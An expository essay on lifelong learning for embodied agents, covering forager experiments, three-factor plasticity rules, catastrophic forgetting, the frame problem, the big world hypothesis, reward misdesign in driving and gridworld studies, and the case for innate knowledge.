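# Lifelong learning without reprogramming: what an embodied agent can be given in advance and what it must learn for itself

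## Embodied agents, preprogramming and plasticity: the basic ideas

Lifelong learning, in robotics and artificial intelligence, is a machine's ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skills for as long as it operates. It matters most for embodied agents, which are robots or simulated creatures that sense and act through a body, so that their actions change what they encounter next. An agent's lifetime is the period in which it acts after it is switched on. Design, training and simulated evolution come before. Preprogramming means fixing the agent's behaviour, knowledge or values during that earlier period. Engineers preprogram an agent when they write its rules by hand, or when they train a neural network and then stop the training.

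A neural network consists of simple units, called neurons after the cells that inspired them, and connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly activity in one neuron drives or holds back the next. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* that developers usually adjust the weights in a separate phase and then deploy the network with its weights frozen. If an agent with frozen weights holds recent inputs in memory, they can still alter what it does next, which is known as in-context adaptation. But its experience doesn't change the weights, and researchers disagree about how much more than in-context adaptation an agent needs in a changing world.

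### A forager in a world that changes

A common toy version of the problem is the forager, a simulated creature that must collect one kind of item and avoid another. *Evolving Plasticity for Autonomous Learning under Changing Environmental Conditions* (Yaman, Iacca and colleagues, 2019) uses a forager on a walled grid of 100 by 100 cells, with 50 green and 50 blue items. The agent sees only the cells to its left, in front and to its right, and at each step it goes left, right or straight on. In "summer" it should collect green items and avoid blue ones. After 5,000 steps "winter" begins and the two colours swap roles, and 5,000 steps later they swap back. The items look the same in both seasons, and only the consequences of touching them change.

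Other studies also change what items are worth to the agent. In *Prediction and Control in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the rewards for red and blue items alternate between -1 and +2 every 150,000 steps. *Environmental variability and network structure determine the optimal plasticity mechanisms* (2023) makes the size of the change adjustable. Food is a mixture of ingredients with values between -1 and 1, and a change of environment multiplies every value by (1 - 2d), where d runs from 0 to 1. At d = 0 the values stay the same, at d = 0.5 every ingredient becomes neutral, and at d = 1 each food becomes an equally strong poison and vice versa. A complete swap is probably harsher than most changes a robot will meet, but it is a good test because an agent that relies on its old knowledge will do worse than one that knows nothing.

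In *Forager*, Tang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) test agents in a setting with mushrooms, some nourishing and some poisonous, whose value can change over time, as food's does when it rots. Popular deep reinforcement learning agents (neural networks that learn by trial and error from rewards) either failed to keep learning or settled into a fixed, mediocre routine. Agents with some memory of the recent past did better, but still did worse than simple search programs.

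### What a designer can fix in advance

A designer can fix four separate things before the forager takes its first step:

- The actions it can take. In the grid these are three moves; in a robot the motors and joints settle much of the matter.
- The worth of particular objects, for instance "green is food".
- The value signal, meaning whatever tells the agent during its lifetime that something was good or bad for it. A designer who writes it as a formula that gives a number for each situation or action has written a reward function. A homeostatic reward measures how far the body's internal variables, such as charge or temperature, are from their set points. Intrinsic motivation is a value signal for learning, novelty or competence itself, with no external task.
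- The rule for learning, which says how experience changes the weights. Designers can write it by hand or find it by search over many simulated lifetimes and then fix it, in which case it is an evolved learning rule.

It is important to distinguish the value signal from the worth of objects, because a designer can build in the first without the second. For example, the designer can build in that damage is bad and leave the agent to learn what causes damage. *Environmental variability and network structure* describes an intermediate case, which allows for inherited expectations about ingredients but leaves the agent to learn their exact values.

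The foraging experiments make the learner look slightly more capable than it is. Yaman and colleagues compute the value signal from a table of situations and actions, and they change the table when the season changes. The experimenters therefore always know what green is worth, even though the agent does not. A robot in a stranger's kitchen would have no experimenter to supply this signal, so its own sensors would have to produce it.

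If the designer fixes the worth of objects and the world then changes, somebody has to reprogram the agent. Engineers notice the failures, rewrite the faulty rules or retrain the network on new data, then test the result and redeploy it. Until they finish, the old version keeps making the same mistakes or stands idle. Yaman and colleagues simulated a simple version of this cycle with a network that could not learn during its lifetime. They improved it offline by hill climbing: they altered all the weights slightly at random and kept the altered network whenever it scored better. The score was the number of correct items collected minus the number of wrong ones. After 1,000 rounds in summer the score was about 55, and it fell to about -55 when the items' values were first swapped, because the network still foraged as skilfully but collected the wrong items. It took roughly another 1,000 rounds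 to get the score back above 55.

### Plasticity and the three-factor rule

The alternative is to let the agent's own experience change it. Plasticity is the capacity of an agent, usually of its network's connections, to change in this way. The best-known account of how connections might do so is a principle that the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949. *Born to Learn* (Soltoggio, Stanley and Risi, 2017) gives its popular form, "neurons that fire together wire together". Hebbian learning changes a connection according to the joint activity of the two neurons it links, so activity in only one of them leaves the connection unchanged.

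Hebbian learning alone cannot teach a forager what to avoid. When an agent walks into a fire, its "fire" neuron and its "approach" neuron are active together, so a purely Hebbian rule would strengthen the link between them. The agent also needs information about the outcome. Brains appear to supply it through neuromodulation, in which chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin alter how strongly, and in which direction, other connections change. In artificial networks, a neuromodulatory signal likewise switches, scales or reverses plasticity elsewhere in the network. Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018), in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, stress that the cells that release these chemicals mostly project to large regions of the brain, so the same signal reaches many connections at once.

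Adding that message to Hebb's two factors gives the three-factor rule:

change in weight = learning rate × input activity × output activity × value signal

Yaman and colleagues start from a version in which each neuron is either active (1) or silent (0), and the value signal is +1 for a desired outcome, -1 for an undesired one and 0 otherwise. The learning rate is a small constant that sets the size of each change. The rule multiplies its terms, so a connection doesn't change if any of them is zero. The value signal therefore alters only the connections between neurons that were both active, even though it is broadcast to the whole network.

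Outcomes often arrive late, so the biological version of the rule relies on an eligibility trace, a temporary mark that joint activity leaves on a connection. The trace fades unless the value signal arrives in time to turn it into a lasting change. Gerstner and colleagues give the example of a baby who gets hold of her bottle at the third attempt. A trace that fades much faster than a single grasp takes would be gone before the milk arrives, while one that lasts much longer would strengthen the two failed grasps almost as much as the successful one. In theory, the trace should therefore last about 0.2 to 2 seconds, the length of an elementary action.

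Now take a forager for which green is poisonous, and assume that the outcome is immediate. The weight from "green" to "approach" is 0.5, the learning rate is 0.1, and the agent approaches unless the weight is negative. At each contact both neurons are active and the value signal is -1, so the change is

0.1 × 1 × 1 × (-1) = -0.1

Each contact with green lowers the weight by 0.1, so five contacts take it from 0.5 to 0. At exactly zero the agent still approaches, so it is punished a sixth time and the weight falls to -0.1. After that, it no longer approaches green. (The neurons of Yaman and colleagues fire only when their summed input is above zero, and with that threshold the agent would stop after five contacts.) The value signal and the learning rule were enough for the agent to learn this without the designer specifying anything about green.

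### The price of learning from contact

The agent needed six harmful contacts to learn to avoid green. A higher learning rate reduces that number. At 0.6, one contact is enough, because it takes the weight from 0.5 to -0.1. But a single false alarm, from one spoiled item or a faulty sensor, then makes the agent avoid green just as quickly. If the first contact destroys the agent, no learning rate helps.

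A long run of rewards also makes a behaviour harder to unlearn. Under the rule as it stands, a hundred rewarded contacts would raise the weight from 0.5 to 10.5, and the agent would then need 106 punishments to give up green. Yaman and colleagues prevent this runaway growth by dividing all the weights coming into a neuron by the square root of the sum of their squares after every change, so that one connection can grow only if others shrink.

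The rule has a worse defect that changing the learning rate cannot fix. Once the agent stops approaching green, the output activity is zero, so the change in weight is 0.1 × 1 × 0 = 0 whatever the value signal. If green becomes good to eat again, one rewarded contact would raise the weight from -0.1 to 0 and the agent would resume eating it. But the agent never makes that contact, so it avoids good food for the rest of its life. The opposite error corrects itself, because an agent that wrongly approaches blue keeps touching it until enough punishments make it stop.

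Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, described this lopsidedness in individuals and organisations and named it the hot stove effect. It is not specific to neurons. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the effect to learners that sample a poorly rated option less often but don't give it up altogether.

The obvious remedy is to try the bad option again occasionally. If the forager approached green on one meeting in fifty regardless of its weight, and learned from the result, it would discover the change after fifty meetings on average. But as long as green stayed bad, it would also have an average of one harmful contact every fifty meetings. People seem to make this trade-off differently at different ages. *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* reports that preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more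 than adults in an approach-avoid task and learned its true structure better.

Yaman and colleagues get their forager out of the trap differently. Their table also includes a punishment for turning away from an item that is currently good, which weakens the connection from that item to turning away. This works, but only somebody who already knows what the item is worth can send the signal. Even with this help, the plain three-factor rule, which they included for comparison, averages a score of 0.2 in the full grid, against 50 for the best of their evolved learning rules and 67 for a hand-coded forager with perfect knowledge. They suspect the score is low partly because a rule that keeps changing the weights after the agent has mastered the task damages what the agent has learned.

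### Forgetting, stability and plasticity

Severe damage of this kind is called catastrophic forgetting: the loss of earlier skills when a network learns new ones. *Continual Learning as a Multiphase Moving-Boundary Problem* (2026) traces it to tasks sharing weights, so that a step that reduces the error on the current task may increase it on an older one. The forager shows a mild case. Walls are bad in both seasons, yet Yaman and colleagues saw their agent bump into a few at the start of each new season, perhaps because relearning the items had shifted weights on which avoiding walls also depended. A learner therefore needs plasticity to take in what is new and stability to keep what is still useful, and the two compete for the same connections. Stability still allows change; Meinert and colleagues' criterion is whether a change harms an ability that still applies or that the agent may need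 again. Overwriting "green is food" is correct in winter, but if summer will return, the old estimate is worth keeping somewhere, and a single weight cannot hold both. Stopping all updates is an easy way to secure stability but gives up plasticity, while replaying all past experience or adding a separate network for every task takes ever more storage or computation. Long training can also cause the opposite failure, loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes less and less able to learn anything new.

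Avoiding both failures is only part of what researchers ask of a lifelong learner. Kudithipudi, Aguilar-Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Biological underpinnings for lifelong learning machines*, list six capabilities:

- transfer and adaptation: reusing knowledge in new circumstances and adjusting quickly, without offline retraining;
- overcoming catastrophic forgetting;
- exploiting task similarity: breaking tasks into parts, such as gripping, that serve in other tasks too;
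- task-agnostic learning: working without anyone to announce that the task has changed or which one applies;
- noise tolerance: coping with conditions and sensor readings that differ from those in training;
- resource efficiency and sustainability: continuing to learn within limited memory, computing power and energy.

They describe the list as centred on useful tasks. It covers in detail how an agent should keep and reuse what it learns, but includes very little on how the agent should tell good from bad, so a machine could have all six capabilities and still depend on somebody else for its value signal. Meinert and colleagues propose ten properties that come somewhat closer to the forager's predicament. They want the agent to learn in one uninterrupted life, with no resets to undo its mistakes, to gather information actively, and to revise how it weighs risks, delays and competing objectives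 as conditions change. They know of no published evaluation in which a single agent shows all ten.

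## The argument that knowledge and values cannot all be specified in advance

If a designer could specify in advance everything an agent would need, the agent would not have to learn, and forgetting and loss of plasticity would not be problems. Researchers have given four reasons to think this is impossible, which concern which facts matter at a given moment, how much an agent can store, what will change after the designer has finished, and what counts as a good outcome. The reasons are independent of one another and support different conclusions about what an agent has to learn.

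### Relevance and the frame problem

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes introduced the frame problem in 1969, in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*. It arose for programs that describe the world in sentences of formal logic and deduce from them what to do. Suppose such a program contains the sentence "if the robot moves a box, the box is in the new place". The program can deduce where the box is, but not that the box is still red or that the door is still open, unless somebody adds sentences to that effect. With 20 actions and 100 properties that an action might alter, there are 2,000 pairs of action and property to consider, and in nearly all of them the action leaves the property unchanged.

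In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett turned this technical difficulty into a wider one with a story about three robots. The first, R1, has to rescue its spare battery from a room that also contains a time bomb. The battery and the bomb are both on a wagon. R1 knows this, but it pulls the wagon out without working out that the bomb will come along. The designers' next robot, R1D1, deduces the side effects of an action before it acts. It proves that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and the bomb goes off while it is working on a proof about how many times the wheels will turn. The third robot has instructions to ignore irrelevant implications, but its bomb explodes while it is still identifying them.

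A designer could easily have saved R1 by adding a rule to check whether the bomb is on the wagon. But that rule is useless in the next room, where the danger might be a wet floor. *Cognition in Context* (Wheeler, 2008) describes the difficulty as explaining how a system without magic can be sensitive to what is relevant in its context.

The logical version of the problem is much less of an obstacle than it was. It arose in systems that could draw conclusions only by formal logic, as Shanahan and Baars point out in a paper discussed in Conscious Entities' *Global workspace beats frame problem* (2010). Few people now expect to build a robot that way, and a trained neural network doesn't go through implications one by one. Dennett's wider version still applies, though, because a network that has learned what matters in one set of rooms may give weight to the wrong things in another.

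The roboticist Rodney Brooks more radically proposed storing as little description of the world as possible and consulting the world instead. Lungarella, Metta and colleagues (2003), in *Developmental robotics*, summarise his 1991 argument that a simple system can behave well in a complex world without a lasting, full-scale internal model, because it can probe its surroundings again whenever it needs to. Kuehn, La Delfa and colleagues (2025), in *Humans Co-exist, So Must Embodied Artificial Agents*, still quote his remark that "The world is its own best model". A robot built on this principle might give the wagon a small tug, see the bomb move with it and stop.

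This approach deals well with the problem of keeping a description up to date, since there is hardly any description to keep, but less well with the problem of relevance. The robot still has to look at the bomb rather than the wallpaper, and it will do so reliably only if its designers chose suitable sensors and reflexes. Some facts also can't be observed until it is too late to act on them. R1, for example, can't find out what a bomb does by probing it. The forager has a milder form of this problem. It has to touch an item to find out whether green is currently food or poison, and the result helps only if it remembers it when it meets the next item.

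Learning doesn't remove the problem of relevance either. When an agent is hurt, it has to work out which of the thousands of things that just happened caused the harm. The three-factor rule has a built-in assumption that the cause came shortly before the harm, which works for a hot stove but fails for a poison that takes a day to act. So the frame problem is a good reason not to rely on a list of facts and their implications, but a learner also needs some built-in bias about what is likely to matter.

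### A world bigger than the agent

Even an agent that always picked out the relevant facts would still need room to store them. Khurram Javed presented the big world hypothesis in a talk at the University of Alberta in March 2023, summarised in Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023*, and in 2024 published it with Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. The hypothesis is that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent. The agent then has no room for the best possible policy (the rule that gives an action for every situation) or for the exact long-run value of each situation. It has to use an approximation, and Javed and Sutton conclude that it should keep correcting the approximation as it goes, which they call tracking.

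No agent could hold a complete model of the world because, as *Embedded World-Models* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2018) points out, the agent is itself part of the world. A complete model would have to include every detail of the agent, and that part alone would be as big as the agent.

The hypothesis is easily confused with the claim that the world changes, but a small agent can gain from continued learning even in a world that never does. Imagine that green items are worth +1 north of a river and -1 south of it, permanently. A forager has room for only one number about green, and it spends long spells on each side. The best number it could keep for life is 0, which is wrong by 1 everywhere. Now let it correct the number by a tenth of the error at every contact. After a long spell in the north the number is close to +1, so just after the agent crosses the river it is wrong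 by about 2. After seven contacts the error is

2 × 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.96

which is already smaller than the error of the lifelong compromise, and it goes on shrinking until the agent crosses back.

The example also shows a weakness in the argument. If the forager had a second number and a sensor that detects which bank it is on, it could store both values and stop learning. Engineers have been adding capacity to networks for years with great success, and very large training sets cover a good deal of what a robot will meet. Sutton and Javed reply, in a podcast interview (Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*), that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. That is plausible, but the part of the world that matters for a particular job may still be small enough for an agent to store. This may be true of a warehouse, though probably not of a city.

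Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, tried to make the constraint inescapable. Earlier work had usually set an explicit limit on the agent's memory or computing power. They find this ad hoc, and it discards the benefits of making agents larger. They instead treat the agent as a small part of a computation that also produces its environment. They illustrate this with the Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. Such a grid can carry out any computation, so a pattern in one finite patch could be an agent. However large the patch is, it is still finite, so there are always sequences of inputs and outputs that the agent cannot produce.

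They then needed a goal that such an agent could always pursue further, and they proposed one called interactivity:

interactivity = K(future behaviour) - K(future behaviour, given past behaviour)

Behaviour here means the sequence of the agent's observations and actions, and K is algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a sequence. An agent that repeats one action forever scores close to zero, because a very short program can describe its future with or without access to its past. An agent that acts at random also scores close to zero, because knowing its past doesn't shorten the long program needed to describe its future. A high score requires behaviour that is complex but predictable from the agent's past.

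No general procedure can compute K, so Lewandowski and colleagues use prediction errors instead. They compare two versions of the agent's predictor, one frozen at the present moment and one that keeps learning, and add up the difference between their squared errors over the coming steps. The agent therefore does best when it seeks out experience that it cannot yet predict but can learn to. If the predictor stops learning, the two versions are identical and the score is zero. This leads to their theorem that an agent that seeks interactivity is limited by its finite capacity and, if it ever stops learning, does worse than it could. Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, had proposed these two properties as requirements for any simulated test of continual learning.

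The theorem is less surprising than it sounds, because the score measures how much the agent gains by learning. It shows that for at least one coherent goal, no amount of capacity is enough and the agent always does worse if it stops learning. Collecting food or cleaning floors may or may not be such a goal. Lewandowski and colleagues call it a speculative thesis that interactivity measures the capability for continually adaptive behaviour.

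Their experiment is equally abstract. The agent has no external environment and observes only its own actions, so it has to invent behaviour that its predictor can keep learning. They compared two kinds of deep network for choosing the actions. In a linear network, every layer only forms weighted sums, so adding layers doesn't let it represent anything a single layer couldn't. In a ReLU network, each neuron also turns negative sums into zero, which lets the network represent much more complicated functions. The linear network sustained its interactivity. Its actions formed a drifting wave that a fixed linear predictor could follow for a short time and a learning one could follow throughout. The ReLU network's interactivity collapsed, and its actions had no predictable structure. Extra width raised the linear network's interactivity slightly, while extra depth raised it a lot but also made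 it fluctuate more.

The result bears on the practical side of the big world hypothesis, because an agent may need to keep learning but have a network that is bad at it. The researchers suspect that the collapse is related to loss of plasticity. The result doesn't show that robots should have linear networks, which couldn't recognise a mushroom. The predictor was linear in both cases, and the task was synthetic.

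### Change after the designer has finished

The size argument would hold even if the world never changed. Robots also encounter things their designers did not anticipate, such as new appliances, a user who wants the table laid differently, or a gripper that has worn smooth.

In *Autonomous Mental Development by Robots and Animals* (2001), Juyang Weng, James McClelland and colleagues made this argument the basis of a research programme. Engineers normally start from a task, decide how the machine should represent it, and write a program for it. Weng and his colleagues proposed that engineers instead design a body suited to the conditions the robot will live in, give it a general developmental program and switch it on. People would then raise the robot by interacting with it, and it would learn tasks the programmer did not know about when writing the program.

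This removes the task from the design but leaves much else in it. Somebody still writes the developmental program before the robot starts. Lungarella and colleagues, who surveyed the young field two years later, say the ingredients of development include early limits on the senses and muscles and a value system that modulates learning. They cite the theory that a newborn's blurred sight is an advantage because it reduces the information the infant has to handle. They also stress that later skills depend on earlier ones. For instance, an infant cannot master reaching without a stable trunk and control of its gaze and head.

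Most robots are still not raised in this way. Kuehn and colleagues call today's embodied agents "stagnant" because developers fix their abilities at one moment in time. The developers assume that the situations a robot will meet follow a fixed pattern, from which they can draw examples for training and testing. Fine-tuning for a particular job doesn't change this, because its examples also come from a fixed set. In their example, handwriting, wear and other marks on a hospital's paper record cards turned out to contribute to physicians' decisions. Such habits differ from ward to ward and keep changing, so even a robot that fitted in perfectly on its first day would gradually fit in less well. Kuehn and colleagues worry that people will then do all the adapting and that workplaces will become more alike, an effect they call steamrolling.

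This is a position paper, and its evidence for steamrolling comes from language models, including an estimate that 35% of computer science abstracts are now in a style typical of such models. A manufacturer could also retrain its robots every month. Whether that is enough depends on how fast things change compared with the updates, and on whether the changes ever reach the manufacturer's data. The data will probably include a new model of dishwasher, but probably not the habits of one ward.

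A robot that does learn may still be tied to choices its designers made. Su (2026), in *Beyond Predefined Learning Objects*, writes the usual arrangement as

Y = f(X)

where X is the set of features the robot takes in, Y is the set of answers it can give, and learning adjusts only the function f between them. A robot that sorts objects by shape and weight can get better at that for ever without noticing that colour has become the best clue, or that it has met a kind of object for which it has no category. Su's proposal is to let the robot revise X, Y, the type of model and its routines as well. In his washing machine example, the robot at first looks at the panel and presses buttons repeatedly until it finds the quick wash, and after several successes it replaces all this with a short fixed sequence. He reports that recognition accuracy rose from 0.419 to 0.845 when the robot could adapt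 its features, and that the average routine shrank from 13 actions to 4. These are one researcher's tests of his own method, so they are better evidence that the limitation is real than that he has overcome it.

Designers can, however, often foresee the kind of change without knowing its size. They know that motors weaken, for example, so they can include a parameter for motor strength and have the robot measure it every morning. This adaptation is too narrow to count as open-ended learning. The argument from change is strongest when designers have not foreseen the kind of change. Even then, their choices limit what the robot can learn, because a robot without a colour sensor will never discover that colour matters.

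### Hand-written rewards

An agent has particular difficulty evaluating objects its designer did not foresee. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) gives the example of a designer, Alice, who writes a reward function for Rob, a robot that crosses different kinds of terrain. Alice would certainly have penalised lava if she had thought of it, but she did not. When Rob comes to some lava, its terrain detector produces a meaningless classification, the reward function turns this into an arbitrary number, and Rob may drive in.

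Experts can make such mistakes even on tasks they know well, such as driving. For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find from leading robotics and machine learning venues. They examined 10 in detail, mostly with help from the papers' authors. For nine of the ten, they could calculate the total reward for a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and for one in which it stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the trip with the crash a higher total.

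Suppose, for example, that a designer gives a car one point per kilometre and takes away 4 for a collision. A crash halfway through a 10-kilometre trip then earns 5 - 4 = 1 point, while staying parked earns 0. Raising the penalty to 20 makes the crash worse than parking, at 5 - 20 = -15 points, but it doesn't make the car safe. A completed trip earns 10 points, so three completed trips and two of these crashes add up to 30 - 30 = 0, the same as never driving. Those five trips cover 40 kilometres, with one collision every 20 kilometres. The penalty in points always equals the number of kilometres per collision at which driving and parking break even, so a designer who wants a million kilometres between collisions has to take away a million points for each one.

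Knox and colleagues made the same calculation for the nine published functions and compared the results with accident figures. Even under the strictest function, a driver could crash 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17 and still be acceptable. The figure for the teenager is a rough estimate, and one of the nine papers concerned a racing game, for which road safety is the wrong standard, but the gap is too large to depend on these details.

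Designers have a reason to keep crash penalties small, because a beginner that crashes constantly will learn never to move if the penalty is too large. Knox and colleagues answer that designers can start with a reasonably good driver, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. They object to leaving the small penalty in place as though it reflected the real goal. They found a similar confusion in at least 13 of the 19 papers, which used reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards for behaviour that usually leads to good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Researchers know ways to add such rewards without changing which behaviour is best, but none of the eight papers with shaping that Knox and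 colleagues studied closely discussed any such guarantee.

All eight teams that described how they designed their reward functions had used trial and error. They wrote a function, trained an agent, looked at what it did and adjusted the numbers. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched people do this under controlled conditions. They recruited 30 participants from four American research universities. Most were PhD students, and the rest were master's students, advanced undergraduates and one postdoctoral researcher. The term "expert" is slightly loose here, because a thorough course in reinforcement learning was enough to qualify.

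In this tiny task, an agent lives on a 6 by 6 grid (4 by 4 for the last 18 participants, after the first 12 had struggled), with food in one corner and water in another. It should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without hunger. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at every step there is a 10% chance that it becomes thirsty. Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward function made up of just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The ten best would get a bonus of $10.

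Booth and colleagues then calculated the best behaviour under each submitted reward function directly, to rule out a poor learning algorithm as the cause of failure. For 53% of the functions, that behaviour failed at the task in at least some layouts. Most of these functions worked when food and water were in adjacent corners but failed when they were in opposite ones. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best (1.0), that being both is worst (-1.0), and that being only hungry (0.3) is better than being only thirsty (-0.35). The best policy under these rewards is to drink for ever and never eat, even though each judgement sounds sensible. An agent that stays at the water collects 0.3 repeatedly, whereas a long walk to the food will probably make it thirsty on the way, and it then receives -1.0 per step. On a nine-step walk, the chance of becoming thirsty is 1 -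 0.9⁹, or about 61%.

The participant had ranked the states by how good they are, as 83% of the group did. A reinforcement learning agent maximises the sum of its rewards over time, but only 30% of participants said anything that took this into account.

Many people also overfitted their reward functions during the trial and error. Of the 22 who tried several functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout, 15 had earlier tried and dropped a function that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. Booth and colleagues also tested 5,196 reward functions by computer. They ranked the functions by how well agents learned the task, then changed only the weight that the agent gives to future rewards and ranked them again. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07 on a scale from -1 to 1. So a reward function that seems to express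 the task well may only suit the learner that its designer happened to test it with. This is worrying for a lifelong learner, because its way of learning may have to work in conditions that no one has tried.

All this comes from a single toy task, as Booth and colleagues acknowledge. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) uses a version of the same task to test whether practitioners choose better reward functions when given a measure of how well each one matches a stakeholder's preferences.

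The 2023 study supports only a limited conclusion, because a correct reward function was available to participants. It gave 1 point for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise. All the available algorithms could learn from it, and for two of them it was the best of the 107 functions tested. Yet 97% of participants added hints. The study is therefore strong evidence against using rewards to tell the agent *how* to succeed, and it gives some support to building in a simple measure of success. Driving is harder because it has no such measure. Progress, collisions, comfort, fuel and the law all matter, and passengers, pedestrians and regulators would weigh them differently.

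Learning during the agent's lifetime does not fix a bad reward function. An agent that keeps improving under the scheme with a 4-point penalty will get better at collecting points for the wrong behavior. If designers cannot write the values down correctly, either the value signal must come from somewhere else or people must be able to correct it later.

### What the arguments leave open

Together, these arguments make it very unlikely that anyone can list in advance every object, consequence and value that an agent in an open world will need. They are much weaker for agents with narrow jobs in controlled places, where the list may be short enough to write.

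A designer who cannot foresee everything can still foresee that fire burns, that unsupported objects fall and that batteries run down. An agent built without this knowledge would have to learn it from experience, and some of those lessons would destroy it. So the argument doesn't imply that designers should build in as little as possible. Even the forager that learned to avoid green started with a value signal, a learning rule and a tendency to approach things.

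The argument also does not imply that learning must change a network's weights. Suppose a forager has frozen weights and one bit of memory, which records whether its last contact with green was harmful. If it was, a fixed rule makes the forager avoid green, apart from an occasional taste to check. This agent copes with any number of summers and winters by in-context adaptation alone. Lewandowski and colleagues' formal version of the big world hypothesis also allows this, because it defines the agent by an internal state that experience updates. Their learning algorithm uses a network's weights as that state, but a memory of recent events would also fit the definition.

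The bit of memory works because its designer foresaw that the value of green might change. A larger memory and a more general fixed rule could cope with changes that nobody foresaw in such detail. But memory is finite, so the agent eventually has to overwrite something and needs a way to decide what to keep.

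## The case for building knowledge in

Many animals have skills they have not had time to learn. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and a spider can hunt from the start. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019) that most animal behaviour comes from the genome, which contains rules for wiring the brain, and that clever learning algorithms explain much less of it than many AI researchers assume.

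He first points out how many examples artificial networks need. Researchers trained one system that answers questions about images on more than 10 million question-answer pairs. A child would have to ask a question every second, day and night, for almost four months to get as many. Algorithms that learn without labelled answers can use far more of what a child sees and hears, but a colt walks within hours of birth, which would leave even these algorithms little time to learn. Some elaborate behaviour also develops regardless of upbringing. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different length and complexity, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents.

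Zador explains the advantage with two imaginary species. Species X performs at 98% of its adult level at birth, while species Y starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. If they end up equally good, X has the advantage because more of its young survive the first month and they can breed sooner. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from his group, includes a simple survival model that shows how large the difference could be. Suppose, for illustration, that each animal faces one test a day, that one failure in ten is fatal, and that Y improves steadily. About 94% of X's young would survive the first 30 days, compared with 44% of Y's.

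The comparison assumes that both species reach the same adult level. Zador accepts that a species that learns may reach a higher level, especially if its surroundings change within an animal's lifetime. An animal that eats fruit can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the groves are. He also thinks inherited and learned abilities usually work together. Human infants, for example, can tell faces apart soon after birth but have to learn whose faces they are.

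Inherited knowledge can speed up learning by narrowing down the possible causes of an outcome. *Origins of Knowledge*, a review of what newly born and hatched animals know, describes how rats connect a taste with sickness more easily than with an electric shock, but connect sights and sounds with a shock more easily than with sickness. A rat with this bias doesn't have to consider everything it saw and heard before it fell ill. Dunlap and Stephens (2014), in *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, bred lines of fruit flies that were prepared to learn from different kinds of experience. An inherited bias of this kind is a good answer to part of the frame problem, because it limits where the animal has to look but still leaves it to learn which food is bad.

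### How much a genome can hold

There is an obvious objection to the idea that animals inherit so much. The human genome has about 3 billion nucleotides, each of which is one of four kinds and so carries two bits, which makes about 6 billion bits in all. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with more than 1,000 connections each. It takes about 37 bits to pick out one neuron from 10¹¹, so a complete list of connections would need at least

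10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

A list of every connection in the human brain would be roughly 600,000 times larger than the genome could hold, even if the genome did nothing else, and the list would not include the connections' strengths. Only very small brains have few enough connections for a genome to list. The worm *C. elegans*, for example, has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, which would fit in its genome.

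*Lost in translation* uses a similar count to argue that much of the brain's functional architecture must differ from person to person. Zador concludes instead that the genome must hold short rules that generate the wiring. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours", for instance, can wire a grid of any size. He suggests that this "genomic bottleneck" may be an advantage, since a rule short enough to fit through it is more likely to work in new situations. The two conclusions are compatible. The count limits how much wiring information an animal can inherit, but it doesn't measure how much information a particular behaviour needs.

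Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether short rules could be enough to specify a working network. They used a small network as the genome. It takes the labels of two neurons in a larger network and outputs the strength of the connection between them, so it can generate the larger network's weights one by one. They trained the larger network briefly, fitted the small one to the result, generated a new larger network from the small one, and repeated the cycle 500 times. In the version that recognised handwritten digits, the larger network had 636,010 parameters and the small one 1,973. A newly generated network recognised 94% of digits before any training, compared with 98% for a fully trained network and 10% for guessing. With a genome of 613 parameters, it recognised 79%.

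The method also worked for two video games and for a simulated cheetah that has to run. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to networks with feedback connections and reports that the generated networks performed as well as directly trained ones on two further tasks. These experiments make Zador's explanation more credible because they show that a very short description can specify a network that performs well, but they don't show how much of any animal's behaviour is inherited.

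### Why engineers fix things in advance

Engineers have other reasons to build knowledge in. A robot arm's manufacturer knows the length of each segment from the drawings, so it would be wasteful to make the arm discover those lengths through thousands of movements. A fixed controller is also easier to analyse. Suppose the arm measures its distance from a target and at each step corrects a fraction k of the error, so that

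new error = (1 - k) × old error

The arm settles on the target for any k between 0 and 2, and above 2 it swings further away at every step. An engineer can prove this before anyone switches the arm on. If the arm adjusts k from experience, the proof that it will settle holds only while k stays between 0 and 2, so the engineer has to limit k to that range or prove that the learning rule keeps it there.

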